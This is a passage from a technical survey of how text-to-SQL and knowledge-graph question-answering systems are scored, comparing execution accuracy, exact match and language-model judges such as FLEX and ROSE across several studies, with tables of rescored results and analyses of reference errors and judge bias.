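Kim and colleagues rescored 50 systems on Spider and BIRD. Average scores rose by 2.6 points on both benchmarks. Systems moved an average of 1.7 places on Spider, where the largest move was eight places, and 2.2 on BIRD, where the largest was five. The table shows seven of BIRD's top ten under FLEX.

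| System | Kind | Execution accuracy (%) | FLEX (%) | Rank by execution accuracy | Rank by FLEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SuperSQL | Hybrid | 57.4 | 64.1 | 3 | 1 |
| CHESS with GPT-4o-mini | Prompted | 59.1 | 62.7 | 1 | 2 |
| TA-ACL | Prompted | 55.7 | 60.0 | 5 | 3 |
| DAIL-SQL, 9 examples | Prompted | 53.5 | 59.3 | 7 | 4 |
| CodeS 15B | Fine-tuned | 56.5 | 57.0 | 4 | 7 |
| CodeS 7B | Fine-tuned | 54.9 | 53.6 | 6 | 8 |
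| CodeS 3B | Fine-tuned | 53.5 | 53.3 | 8 | 9 |

The three CodeS models gain almost nothing or lose points, while the others gain 3.6 to 6.7 points. Kim and colleagues found that execution accuracy marked wrong answers as correct at similar rates for all kinds of system, but marked fewer right answers as wrong for fine-tuned ones. They suggest this is because fine-tuned systems write queries structured like the benchmark's, so the results have the expected columns and format.

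This conflicts with Ascoli and colleagues' finding that execution accuracy overrates prompted systems. The disagreement is clearest for one pair of systems that both studies scored on BIRD's development set. Pei and colleagues scored versions of the same pair on Mini-Dev with ROSE, another metric that uses a language model to judge whether a query answers the question.

| Study | Metric | SuperSQL (%) | CodeS 15B (%) | SuperSQL's lead (points) |
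|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascoli and colleagues | Execution accuracy | 52.1 | 51.6 | +0.5 |
| Ascoli and colleagues | ETM | 33.1 | 36.2 | −3.1 |
| Kim and colleagues | Execution accuracy | 57.4 | 56.5 | +0.9 |
| Kim and colleagues | FLEX | 64.1 | 57.0 | +7.1 |
| Pei and colleagues | Execution accuracy | 53.7 | 50.8 | +3.0 |
| Pei and colleagues | ROSE | 61.2 | 49.0 | +12.2 |

All three studies set out to correct execution accuracy, and SuperSQL is slightly ahead on that metric in each. It falls behind under ETM, which requires equivalence to the reference, but leads by a wide margin under FLEX and ROSE, which judge queries against the question. The ETM gap is within the noise of an unpaired comparison, but the FLEX and ROSE gaps are not. FLEX and ROSE are more relevant to someone who wants answers to questions, provided that their judge models are reliable.

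### ROSE and the newest prompted models

When the results differ, ROSE first has a model judge, without access to the reference, whether the system's query answers the question. If that model approves the query, a second model uses the reference to challenge the decision. When the results match, ROSE runs only the second step.

Pei and colleagues used ROSE to rescore 19 systems on the 500 Mini-Dev questions, with OpenAI's o3 as judge. Under execution accuracy, GPT-5 with a simple prompt scores 55.7% and the fine-tuned CSC-SQL scores 71.5%. Under ROSE, GPT-5 leads 88.9% to 78.3%. Both gaps are far larger than sampling noise would explain. GPT-5's execution accuracy is also lower than that of prompted systems that use older, weaker models but add several processing steps.

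An OpenAI judge model might favour queries from another OpenAI model. This bias can't be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek-Chat also gains 20 points under ROSE when used without extra processing steps, while CSC-SQL gains 7.

Pei and colleagues also compared the metrics with expert judgments on 585 queries from Spider and BIRD. ROSE matched the experts' judgments on 91.8% of the queries, execution accuracy on 55.9% and ETM on 35.6%. The reported figures imply that the experts accepted about 73% of the queries, execution accuracy about 30% and ETM about 8%. This is strong evidence that equivalence to the reference is a poor measure of whether a query answers the question.

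The low figure for execution accuracy is less informative because the sample was unusual. Only about a fifth of the queries in its Spider half were correct by execution accuracy, but two of the three systems that supplied them score over 80% on the full benchmark. The sample must therefore contain far more mismatches than a normal test. It also excludes every query on which the two experts disagreed, which probably removed many of the hardest cases.

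The experts themselves sometimes judged a query by its result on the current data. In about half of the 29 BIRD cases where ROSE's verdict differed from theirs, ROSE rejected a query that gave the right result on BIRD's database but could fail on another. One such query counts loans when the question asks for accounts, which gives the right number as long as no account has two running loans.

### Correcting the references

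Much of the dispute over metrics would disappear if the reference queries were correct. In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin, Choi and colleagues (2026) found errors in 52.8% of Mini-Dev's examples, counting ambiguous questions and wrong background information as well as faulty queries. They then corrected a random sample of 100 BIRD development questions, 48 of which needed changes, and measured the execution accuracy of 16 systems on both versions.

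CHESS rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to a tie for first, while the fine-tuned CodeS 15B fell from 56% to 52%. Correcting the reference query alone turned 12 CHESS failures into successes. In five of these, the annotators had forgotten to remove duplicates before counting. CodeS had made the same mistake on two of those five questions and lost credit for them once the references were corrected. This is direct evidence, though from only two questions, that a fine-tuned system can get credit for sharing the annotators' errors.

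Some systems moved by as many as nine places, and Spearman's correlation between the two rankings was only 0.32. With 100 questions, each score is uncertain by almost ten points either way, so a particular system's new rank means little. But the original ranking on the same 100 questions had a correlation of 0.85 with the ranking on the full development set, so the small sample alone doesn't explain the changes in rank.

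*SALUS* (2026) reports that the best scores are now above 80% on BIRD and 90% on Spider 2.0. If BIRD's secret test set has as many errors as Mini-Dev, a system at that level must be matching many faulty references. Further gains in execution accuracy could then come from learning the annotators' habits, and a system that answers more questions correctly could score lower.

### Looser ways of comparing results

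Several papers from 2026 keep execution matching but relax the comparison of the two tables. The usual complaint is about columns. *NL2SQLBench* (2026) cites a BIRD question that asks for the names of certain playing cards. The reference query returns only their ID numbers, so a system that returns the names fails. The paper recommends storing several acceptable queries for each question.

*ARCS* (2026) accepts results with extra columns. If a question about revenue doesn't specify gross or net, a system can return both in one table and get full credit. *Enabling Privacy-Preserving Natural Language Access to Industrial Smart Meter Data* (2026) reports both strict and relaxed versions of execution accuracy. The relaxed version ignores column names and order and allows extra columns, as long as the number of rows is the same. The differences between the versions show how much credit a system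 loses to each kind of formatting.

Allowing extra columns has the same weakness as any-hit. A system that returns every column in the table can't fail by choosing the wrong column, but the user has to find the answer among the others. *SQLMorph* (2026) avoids this by calculating precision and recall over the cells of the returned table. If the reference returns ten names and the system returns the same names with ten ages, recall is 1, precision is 0.5 and F1 is 0.67. If the reference returns 20 dogs and the system leaves out two because they are over ten, precision is 1, recall is 0.9 and F1 is 0.95. Ordinary execution accuracy gives zero in both cases.

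The second score also shows a drawback of partial credit. The system that misunderstood the question has a higher F1 than the one that answered correctly but also included the ages.

### SPARQL and Cypher

The same methods apply to graph query languages. The reference answers in WebQSP and CWQ are the results of SPARQL queries, so when a system writes a query, answer-set F1 on those benchmarks amounts to execution matching with partial credit. GrailQA uses exact match on logical forms, which is closer to ESM because it compares queries rather than results.

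Cypher is a query language for property graphs, in which both entities and relations can have details such as dates. A Cypher query can return an entity's name, its whole record or a path through several entities. The extra-column problem recurs here because a strict comparison rejects a whole record when the reference returns only the name.

In both languages, a wrong query can also match the reference query by chance when both return nothing. For example, a query that follows a relation in the wrong direction usually finds nothing, so it would get credit if the reference query also came back empty because a fact is missing from the graph. A benchmark can avoid this by leaving out questions whose reference result is empty.

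## Language models as judges of answer equivalence

FLEX and ROSE use a language model to judge whether a database query answers a question. Researchers also use language models to mark short written answers. The model reads the question, the reference answer and the system's output, then decides whether the output agrees with the reference. A good judge accepts "Federal Republic of Germany" when the reference is "Germany", which exact match rejects. It also rejects "The capital is Sydney, not Canberra" when the reference is "Canberra", which containment match accepts.

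### Judging with and without a reference

A judge replaces the string comparison, but researchers still have to decide what counts as a correct answer. Suppose a system answers the Switzerland question with "German, French, Italian and Rumantsch". A judge that can match "Rumantsch" to its other name, "Romansh", should accept this. For output A, "German", the verdict depends on the prompt. The judge should accept it, as any-hit does, if prompted to check whether the output names a correct answer, but reject it, as whole-set match does, if prompted to check whether the output agrees with the whole reference. ListQA keeps name matching separate from scoring by having the judge match pairs of names and a program calculate F1 from the matches.

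Without a reference, the judge has to work out the answer itself, so it is likely to be wrong on many of the questions that are also hard for the tested systems. FLEX's judge, for example, agreed with experts much less often without the reference query. The reversal of Gemma and Qwen on biology questions, described earlier, also came from a judge without a reference.

A reference answer makes judging easier, but the judge can then repeat the reference's errors. If it follows WebQSP's reference, it will accept Ollanta Humala as the current president of Peru and reject the actual president.

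### Calling the judge only when exact match fails

Zhang and colleagues, who audited WebQSP and CWQ, built KGQAGen-10k as a more reliable benchmark. It has 10,787 questions that GPT-4.1 generated from Wikidata, of which 1,079 are for testing. They found 96.3% of a sample of 300 correct. Their marking rule has two stages:

1. Normalise the answer and the reference, and accept the answer if they are equal.
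2. If they differ, ask GPT-4o-mini whether they mean the same, and accept the answer if it agrees.

They then recalculate Hit@1, precision, recall and F1 from the combined verdicts. The table gives Hit@1, which they define by the first-answer rule. "Memory" means the model saw only the question. The last two systems received the exact facts needed for the answer.

| System | How it answers | Exact match (%) | Two-stage rule (%) | Gain (points) |
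|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Memory | 7.2 | 12.9 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Memory | 9.3 | 12.4 | 3.2 |
| RoG | Fine-tuned, with knowledge base | 21.3 | 28.9 | 7.6 |
| Mistral 7B | Memory | 26.5 | 34.4 | 7.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Memory | 34.1 | 44.4 | 10.3 |
| GPT-4 | Memory | 45.0 | 54.5 | 9.5 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | Memory | 45.5 | 55.2 | 9.7 |
| GPT-4o | Memory | 47.9 | 57.5 | 9.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | Memory | 50.1 | 60.0 | 9.9 |
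| GCR | Prompted, with trained search | 52.5 | 62.8 | 10.4 |
| Think-on-Graph | Prompted, with knowledge base | 52.6 | 63.0 | 10.5 |
| Plan-on-Graph | Prompted, with knowledge base | 54.0 | 64.0 | 9.9 |
| Llama 2 7B | Given the facts | 73.1 | 77.8 | 4.6 |
| GPT-4o | Given the facts | 89.6 | 92.2 | 2.6 |

Only one of the 91 model pairs changes order. Llama 3.1 8B leads Llama 2 7B by 22 questions under exact match and trails it by five under the two-stage rule. Neither model had trained on the benchmark. This is also the only pair that changes order under the other metrics.

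No prompted system changes rank relative to a fine-tuned one under the two-stage rule. RoG is the only system in the table whose answering model was trained on KGQAGen-10k's questions. Under exact match, the closest systems score 5 points above it and 12 points below, so its rank would change only if the gains from switching to the two-stage rule differed by more than those gaps. GCR trained the component that searches the knowledge base, but it belongs with the prompted systems because GPT-4o without fine-tuning writes its answers. It trails Think-on-Graph by one question under exact match and by two under the two-stage rule. The benchmark therefore provides little evidence about close comparisons between prompted and fine-tuned systems.

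The two-stage rule can add credit but never remove it. Let *m* and *f* be exact match's missed and false credit. If the judge accepts a share *r* of the correct answers that exact match rejected and a share *q* of the wrong ones, the new error rates are

missed credit = *m*(1 − *r*)

false credit = *f* + (1 − *f*)*q*

When *f* is close to zero, a system with true accuracy *a* gains *amr* + (1 − *a*)*q*. The first term is credit for correct answers, and the second is undeserved credit, which is larger for weak systems because they give more wrong answers. If the judge accepts 5% of wrong answers, for example, a system that is right 10% of the time gains 4.5 undeserved percentage points, and one that is right 60% of the time gains 2.

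Llama 2's score nearly doubles under the two-stage rule. It may have worded many correct answers unusually, or GPT-4o-mini may have marked too many of its wrong answers as correct. Zhang and colleagues describe no human check of GPT-4o-mini's judgments, so their results don't distinguish between these explanations.

### Systems that copy names from the knowledge base

How much a system gains from the two-stage rule seems to depend on where it gets its names. Of the answers that the rule accepted from Llama 2 7B on its own, 44% had failed exact match. The share was 26% for RoG, a fine-tuned Llama 2 7B with access to the knowledge base, and 6% when Llama 2 received the exact facts. Supplying the facts to GPT-4o reduced its share from 17% to 3%. A model with "Germany" in its input will probably write "Germany", so exact match rejects fewer of its correct answers even if the model wasn't trained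 on the benchmark.

Results on GTSQA, a benchmark of Wikidata questions with 1,622 in its test set, support this explanation. *Ground-Truth Subgraphs for Better Training and Evaluation of Knowledge Graph Augmented LLMs* compares containment match with the verdicts of a GPT-5-mini judge.

| System | Reads the knowledge base? | Containment match, any-hit (%) | Judge (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
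| Ministral 8B | No | 10.7 | 13.5 | 2.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | 17.1 | 21.0 | 3.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | No | 20.9 | 25.7 | 4.8 |
| Mistral Large | No | 23.6 | 26.6 | 3.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | No | 31.4 | 36.2 | 4.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | No | 34.0 | 39.0 | 5.0 |
| Plan-on-Graph | Yes | 41.7 | 44.1 | 2.3 |
| SR | Yes | 51.8 | 53.5 | 1.7 |
| Think-on-Graph | Yes | 53.0 | 55.1 | 2.0 |
| GCR | Yes | 56.6 | 58.5 | 1.9 |
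| RoG | Yes | 67.5 | 70.3 | 2.8 |
| SubgraphRAG | Yes | 78.2 | 79.5 | 1.2 |

Replacing containment match with a language model judge raises scores by 3 to 5 points for models answering from memory and by 1 to 3 points for those reading the knowledge base, but the order of the twelve systems stays the same. Containment match already accepts answers with extra words, so the judge has fewer mistakes to correct than in KGQAGen-10k. Many of the mistakes it does correct probably involve alternative names and paraphrases.

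On KGQAGen-10k, switching from exact match to the judge raised Think-on-Graph's score as much as it raised GPT-4o's when GPT-4o answered from memory. But Think-on-Graph beat GPT-4o by only 5 points under exact match, so it probably still answered many questions from memory. On GTSQA, Think-on-Graph used GPT-5-mini and beat GPT-5-mini alone by 22 points.

GTSQA doesn't compare prompted and fine-tuned answering models, because GPT-5-mini writes the final answer for all six systems that read the knowledge base. These include RoG, whose fine-tuned part only searches for evidence.

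### Small changes in score

*BYOKG-RAG* (Mavromatis, Adeshina and colleagues, 2025) describes a prompted system that combines several ways of searching a knowledge base. On 500 WebQSP questions, the system scored 86.6% by string matching and 86.8% by a judge, a difference of one question. On 500 CWQ questions, it scored 73.6% and 74.2%, a difference of three questions. The paper calls the string-matching score Hit@1 in this comparison, but its description of the metric matches any-hit.

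The small differences make sense for this system because its prompt requires entity names without explanation, and the retrieved facts include the names that Freebase uses. These differences don't establish that a judge is unnecessary for comparing systems, because Mavromatis and colleagues checked only one system. Claude 3.5 Sonnet both wrote and judged the answers, so the judge may also have made some of the same mistakes as the system.

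A nearly unchanged average can also hide many wrong verdicts. *ReCoQA* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026; not the KGQAGen-10k team) tested four models on Chinese questions about buying a home, with answers drawn from a property database and a map service. GPT-OSS-120B, also the judge in ListQA, marked the final responses.

| Model | Exact match (%) | Judge (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
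| Qwen3 30B | 82.60 | 82.29 | −0.31 |
| GLM-4.5 Air | 73.36 | 73.09 | −0.27 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 69.89 | 69.92 | +0.03 |
| Qwen3 8B | 67.07 | 66.84 | −0.23 |

The largest change, 0.31 percentage points, amounts to about nine questions in a test set of roughly 2,900, and the order of the models doesn't change. But the judge made errors in both directions: it rejected correct lists because their items were in reverse order, and it accepted a list of places when the question asked how many there were. Errors like these can cancel in the average, and the two kinds would favour different systems, since a model that counts properly gains nothing when the judge accepts a list in place of a number.

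ReCoQA concludes that exact match was the more reliable metric for its benchmark. This seems right, because most answers are numbers or names taken straight from a database, and a short program can compare these without error. The benchmark's version of exact match also compares lists item by item.

### A judge with a step-by-step procedure

Judges help most when a correct answer can be worded in many ways. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) investigates whether language models store facts that they fail to express. It uses about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels, with 1,000 answers to each question sampled from each of three models. This required a way to decide which answers were correct.

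Their judge was Alibaba's Qwen2.5 14B, which is larger than the three tested models and comes from a different family. A simple prompt didn't work well enough, even when it asked the judge to reason first, so they wrote a fixed procedure. For questions about spouses it has four steps:

1. If the reference isn't a person, report a faulty reference.
2. If the proposed answer isn't a person, mark it incorrect.
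3. If both refer to exactly the same person, mark the answer correct.
4. Check that they really are two different people. If so, mark the answer incorrect, and otherwise report an error.

The first step would catch a reference of the wrong type, such as WebQSP's "2005" as the answer to where Andy Murray started playing tennis. It wouldn't catch an outdated reference, such as the name of a former president, because the answer is still the right type. The prompt also includes instructions to ignore spelling errors and hedging, so a model doesn't lose credit for writing "it is possible that" before the right name.

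The judge graded only the answers that exact match had rejected, as in KGQAGen-10k. Gekhman and colleagues checked 1,080 of its verdicts by hand, half acceptances and half rejections. In the table, precision is the share of accepted answers that were correct, and recall is the share of correct answers that the method accepted. Gekhman and colleagues treat exact match's precision as 100% by definition.

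| Question about | Judge precision (%) | Judge recall (%) | Exact match recall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spouse | 96.4 | 100 | 19.5 |
| Author | 94.0 | 100 | 35.0 |
| Manufacturer | 90.8 | 100 | 18.6 |
| Record label | 100 | 100 | 39.6 |

The precision figures are good evidence that the judge accepted many correct answers that exact match had missed, and few wrong ones. On the spouse questions, exact match accepted 669 answers, and the judge correctly accepted an estimated 2,757 more.

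The recall of 100% is much less certain. The judge rejected 311,324 spouse answers, and Gekhman and colleagues found no correct ones among the 135 they checked. That result is compatible with up to about 2% of the rejected answers being correct. At 2%, the judge would have missed more than 6,000 correct answers, nearly twice as many as the judge and exact match found together. Gekhman and colleagues acknowledge that true recall is probably slightly below 100%, but their sample doesn't rule out a much lower figure.

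In an ordinary test, exact match would probably reject a smaller share of correct answers than its low recall here suggests. The totals amount to fewer than 250 answers per spouse question for each model, so the study seems to have counted each distinct wording once. A single reference can match only about one wording, and every other correct wording counts as a miss. In an ordinary test, each system answers once and often uses the most common name.

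### Judging in Telugu

A judge also needs to understand the language of the answers. The VākQA benchmark (Akkiraju, Kolluru and colleagues, 2026) draws 2,001 factual questions in Telugu, a language of southern India, from quiz videos. Five native speakers rated 400 answers to 100 questions from 1 (irrelevant) to 5 (fully correct). Four judge models then received the question, the reference, the answer and the same rating scale.

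The table reports Spearman's correlation between the judge's ratings of individual answers and the average human rating. A positive mean error means the judge rated answers higher on average than the humans did.

| Judge or metric | Correlation with humans | Mean error (points on the 1–5 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.86 | −0.28 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.81 | +0.34 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.80 | −0.07 |
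| Gemma 3 4B | 0.57 | +0.31 |
| Token-level F1 | 0.49 | not comparable |
| Exact match | 0.37 | not comparable |

Every judge correlates better with the human ratings than exact match or F1 does, although the smallest judge is only slightly ahead of F1. The judges' correlations may be a little too high because Akkiraju and colleagues refined the prompt to improve agreement with the human ratings and left out 20 answers on which the annotators disagreed most.

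Some of the judges' errors resemble those of string matching. When asked for the date of World Meteorological Day, a system answered "March 23", while the reference answer was "March twenty-three". Gemini gave this answer a 5 and Gemma 3 12B gave it a 1. A system that writes numbers as digits would lose credit with Gemma, as it would under exact match.

The difference between the two judges also seems to depend on which system they are rating. On the human-rated answers, Gemma 3 12B's ratings averaged 0.62 points higher than Gemini's. But when both judges rated Gemini's answers to all 2,001 questions, Gemma gave a lower rating than Gemini on 46% and a higher one on 21%. Three-quarters of the human-rated answers came from Gemma models, so each judge may have favored its own family. Gemma 3 12B may also rate poor answers too high and good ones too low, which would fit these results because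 Gemini's answers were better overall. Either way, the choice of judge could change the gap between the two families.

Akkiraju and colleagues used Gemini to judge the answers in their main results, including its own. On questions given as Telugu text, Gemini averaged 3.63 and the best open model, Gemma 3 27B, averaged 2.55. That gap is much larger than Gemini's mean error as a judge, so bias towards its own answers is unlikely to explain all of it. A gap of a few tenths of a point would be harder to trust.

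### Do judges favour related models?

The KGQAGen-10k scores allow a rough test for favouritism when the judge has a reference. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-Chat score within 0.6 points of each other under exact match. With OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini as the judge, GPT-4 gained 9.5 points and DeepSeek-Chat 9.7, so there is no sign that the judge preferred an OpenAI model. The CUS-QA results also show no sign of favouritism, because Llama 3.3 70B gave its own Czech answers a slightly lower score than human annotators did.

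The GTSQA results are less reassuring. Among models answering from memory, the three from OpenAI gained 4.8 to 5.0 points when GPT-5-mini judged the answers instead of containment match, while the three others gained 2.8 to 3.9. Mistral Large's lead over GPT-4o-mini fell from 2.7 points to 0.9. These results are consistent with the judge favouring OpenAI models, but those models may instead have used more wordings that containment match wrongly rejected. Human grading of Mistral Large's and GPT-4o-mini's answers would distinguish between the two explanations.

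The evidence of unequal treatment is stronger for judges that compare two responses without a reference. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, November 2026) is a preregistered study of 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people see responses from two anonymous systems and vote for the one they prefer. Five judge models chose between the same pairs of responses, and Han and Kim ranked the nine systems by each judge's choices.

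| Judge | Kendall's tau with the human ranking | Pairs of systems in the opposite order (of 36) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.889 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.889 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.667 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.667 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.167 | 15 |

These results measure preferences between responses, not whether an answer matches a reference. Many Arena requests have no single right answer, and each human verdict is one person's vote. A low tau therefore means that a judge's preferences differ from the voters'. It doesn't measure whether GPT-6 Luna can recognise two names for the same person. The smaller Claude Haiku came closer to the human ranking than Opus and Sonnet, but Han and Kim note that this doesn't make its verdicts more correct.

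Opus, Sonnet and Flash-Lite favoured systems from their own provider more than human voters did. Haiku favoured its provider's systems less than the voters did, and GPT-6 Luna, made by OpenAI, strongly favoured Anthropic's systems over OpenAI's. A judge from a different company than the tested systems can therefore still be biased.

Repeating the test with a second judge may not reveal the first judge's mistakes. Human voters clearly preferred one system over the other in 23 pairs. Haiku and Flash-Lite each matched the human preference in 22 of them and made the same mistake in the remaining pair.

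### When a judge makes a comparison fairer

A judge only has to recover some of the missed credit to correct a ranking. In the invented strict example from earlier, missed credit cost the more accurate prompted system 20 points and the fine-tuned system 3.5, which put the prompted one behind. Suppose a judge recovers a share *r* of the rejected correct answers from both systems and accepts no wrong ones. Their scores become

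prompted: 0.600 + 0.200*r*

fine-tuned: 0.665 + 0.035*r*

The prompted system moves ahead once *r* exceeds about 0.39. Even a mediocre judge would restore the right order here, because the strict metric's errors are so uneven between systems. Exact match's errors were also very uneven in the real comparison between InstructGPT and systems fine-tuned for NQ-Open.

A language model judge can do more harm than good when string matching already treats two systems almost equally. Suppose the systems' true accuracies are 80% and 78%, and an item-by-item comparison marks both without error. A judge that rejects 4% of the first system's correct answers and 1% of the second's would score them 76.8% and 77.2%, reversing their order, even though its overall agreement with humans would be excellent. The risk is greatest when systems are close on benchmarks like ReCoQA, where answers have a fixed form,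 and when the judge handles the answers' language poorly.

To tell which case applies, researchers need human marks for each system, because an overall agreement rate can hide a difference between systems. With small samples, they can detect only large differences. For example, with 200 correct answers from each of two systems and missed credit around 5%, the 95% margin on the difference in missed credit is about 4 percentage points.

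With the two-stage rule, part of this check takes little work. Exact match rarely accepts a wrong answer, so almost all of the false credit must be among the answers that the judge added. For Hit@1 on KGQAGen-10k, the judge added 82 answers for RoG and 107 for GPT-4.1. Across all 14 systems it added about 1,200, not many more than the 1,080 that Gekhman and colleagues marked by hand.
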